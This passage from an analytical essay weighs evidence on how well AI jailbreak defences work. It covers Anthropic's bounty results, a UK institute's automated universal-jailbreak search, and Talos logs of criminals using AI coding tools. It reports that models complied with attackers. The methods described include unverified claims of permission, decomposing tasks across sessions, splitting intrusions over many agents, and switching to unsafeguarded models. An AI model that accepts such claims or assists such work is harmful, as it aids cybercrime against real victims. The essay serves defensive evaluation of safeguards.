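The rate per query depends on the attackers as well as the defence. The UK institute's cheap automated search found one universal jailbreak in about 660,000 queries, or 0.15 per 100,000, which is lower than any rate in the table. A more automated red-teaming round could therefore make a defence look better. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excludes people who used the programme for other purposes, but would also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

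Effort is hard to measure in hours because participants reported their own development time, and nobody can easily verify it or say how much they had learned from attacking earlier systems. The total of 1,736 hours for the newest system comes from server logs, which miss any work done elsewhere. Finding one vulnerability in that time is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 310 hours to one in nearly 70,000.

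Cunningham and colleagues note that the fastest discovery took longer on the newest system (30 hours) than on any other. This comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries. If discoveries took 30 hours on average, with the random variation typical of waiting times, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that measures other than the rate per query depend much more on the amount of red-teaming.

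Anthropic changed the rules halfway through the series. For the two-stage cascade and the newest system, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, with their rubrics. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on fewer, and stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. The practice material and higher rewards should have led to more discoveries. Lower rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which also counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. Free queries may have encouraged people to send more, which would lower the number of discoveries per query. It isn't clear whether the changes made the later systems look better or worse.

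The definition of harm also depends on a strict cutoff. An attack that produced 45% of an unprotected model's detail on all eight questions would have fallen just short of the 50% threshold, even though an attacker could ask again and fill some of the gaps. Because the threshold is relative to the unprotected model, it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. Half the detail from a very capable model may help an attacker more than a complete answer from an older one.

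Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the newest system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". This is true if a universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight questions. But the paper's definition requires only most of them, and the single vulnerability found must have worked on six or seven, so it would count as universal.

The most serious doubt arises because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although the bounty programme had produced no attack that answered all eight questions. The programme's result accurately reflected what its participants achieved but was misleading about the system's security. For the newest system, the paper reports a similar result from a similar programme, and no separate attempt by such experts. That result is therefore best treated as evidence about what capable individuals can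 do by hand for a reward of up to $35,000.

### What real attackers typed

Most attackers on a public service are not researchers. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed prompt logs and other files that criminals and some legitimate security testers had left on computers. The logs came mainly from AI programming tools.

Talos found that most of the time, users simply said they were allowed to do what they were asking, and the model complied. It found no encoding or other elaborate techniques. Some users also split risky work across sessions, as in a decomposition attack, or saved a general claim of permission where the model would read it in every later session. In the best-organised case, the operators spread an intrusion over more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or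 no sign that the models resisted.

Some refusals held, but others came too late or led the attacker to switch models. One model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, and also declined to make a form for stealing passwords. One attacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, met growing resistance only after the model had supplied the basic attack software. Another argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards and completed the work.

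These cases are very different from a search with 660,000 queries. They also suggest testing how many harmful requests succeed when they include a plain, unverified claim of permission, a test that a laboratory could easily neglect. The test also needs harmless requests with the same kind of claim, because real security testers make such claims too. One apparently legitimate researcher in the logs had used a model to document more than 40 security flaws for a company's reward programme.

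Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave files behind, so the logs probably under-represent skilled attackers who cover their tracks. The analysis doesn't give the share of requests that models refused, so no attack success rate can be calculated from it. It also concerns cybercrime, where a harmful request often looks exactly like honest work. A claim of permission should help an attacker much less with a question about making a nerve agent, because hardly anyone has permission to make one.

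### How much cost is enough

This evidence could mean that a defence only has to make attacks require a lot of time, effort or money. The UK institute says its search took months, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Judging by the Talos logs, many real attackers put in far less effort. A defence that takes an expert 30 hours to break would probably stop most of them.

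The other reading is that any defence will fail if an attacker can search it for weaknesses. The UK institute describes its search as a general algorithm that better classifiers alone may not stop, and recommends monitoring across many interactions instead. Such a tool also has to be developed only once. A universal jailbreak can then spread to people who could never have found it themselves. Language models already write attack software for people who can barely program, as in several of the Talos cases.

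The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the strongest evidence for the second doesn't measure the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and say that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. They also accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Their results show that a provider shouldn't promise that nobody will get through, but leave open whether a provider gains by making attacks harder.

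The value of stopping most attacks depends on the harm and on what else the attacker can use. For ordinary cybercrime, stopping most attempts is worthwhile even if some succeed, although the benefit is smaller when a model without safeguards can do the same job. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one success may be too many, so a provider should plan for an attacker with money and patience. It should therefore give more weight to the results of tests by informed, well-funded attackers than to those of the bounty programme.

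The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also matters less if one attacker can find it and share it with everyone else. Testers can measure this by giving a finished jailbreak to someone who had no part in the search, on a new account with normal monitoring and bans, and recording how many forbidden questions the model answers before the jailbreak stops working.
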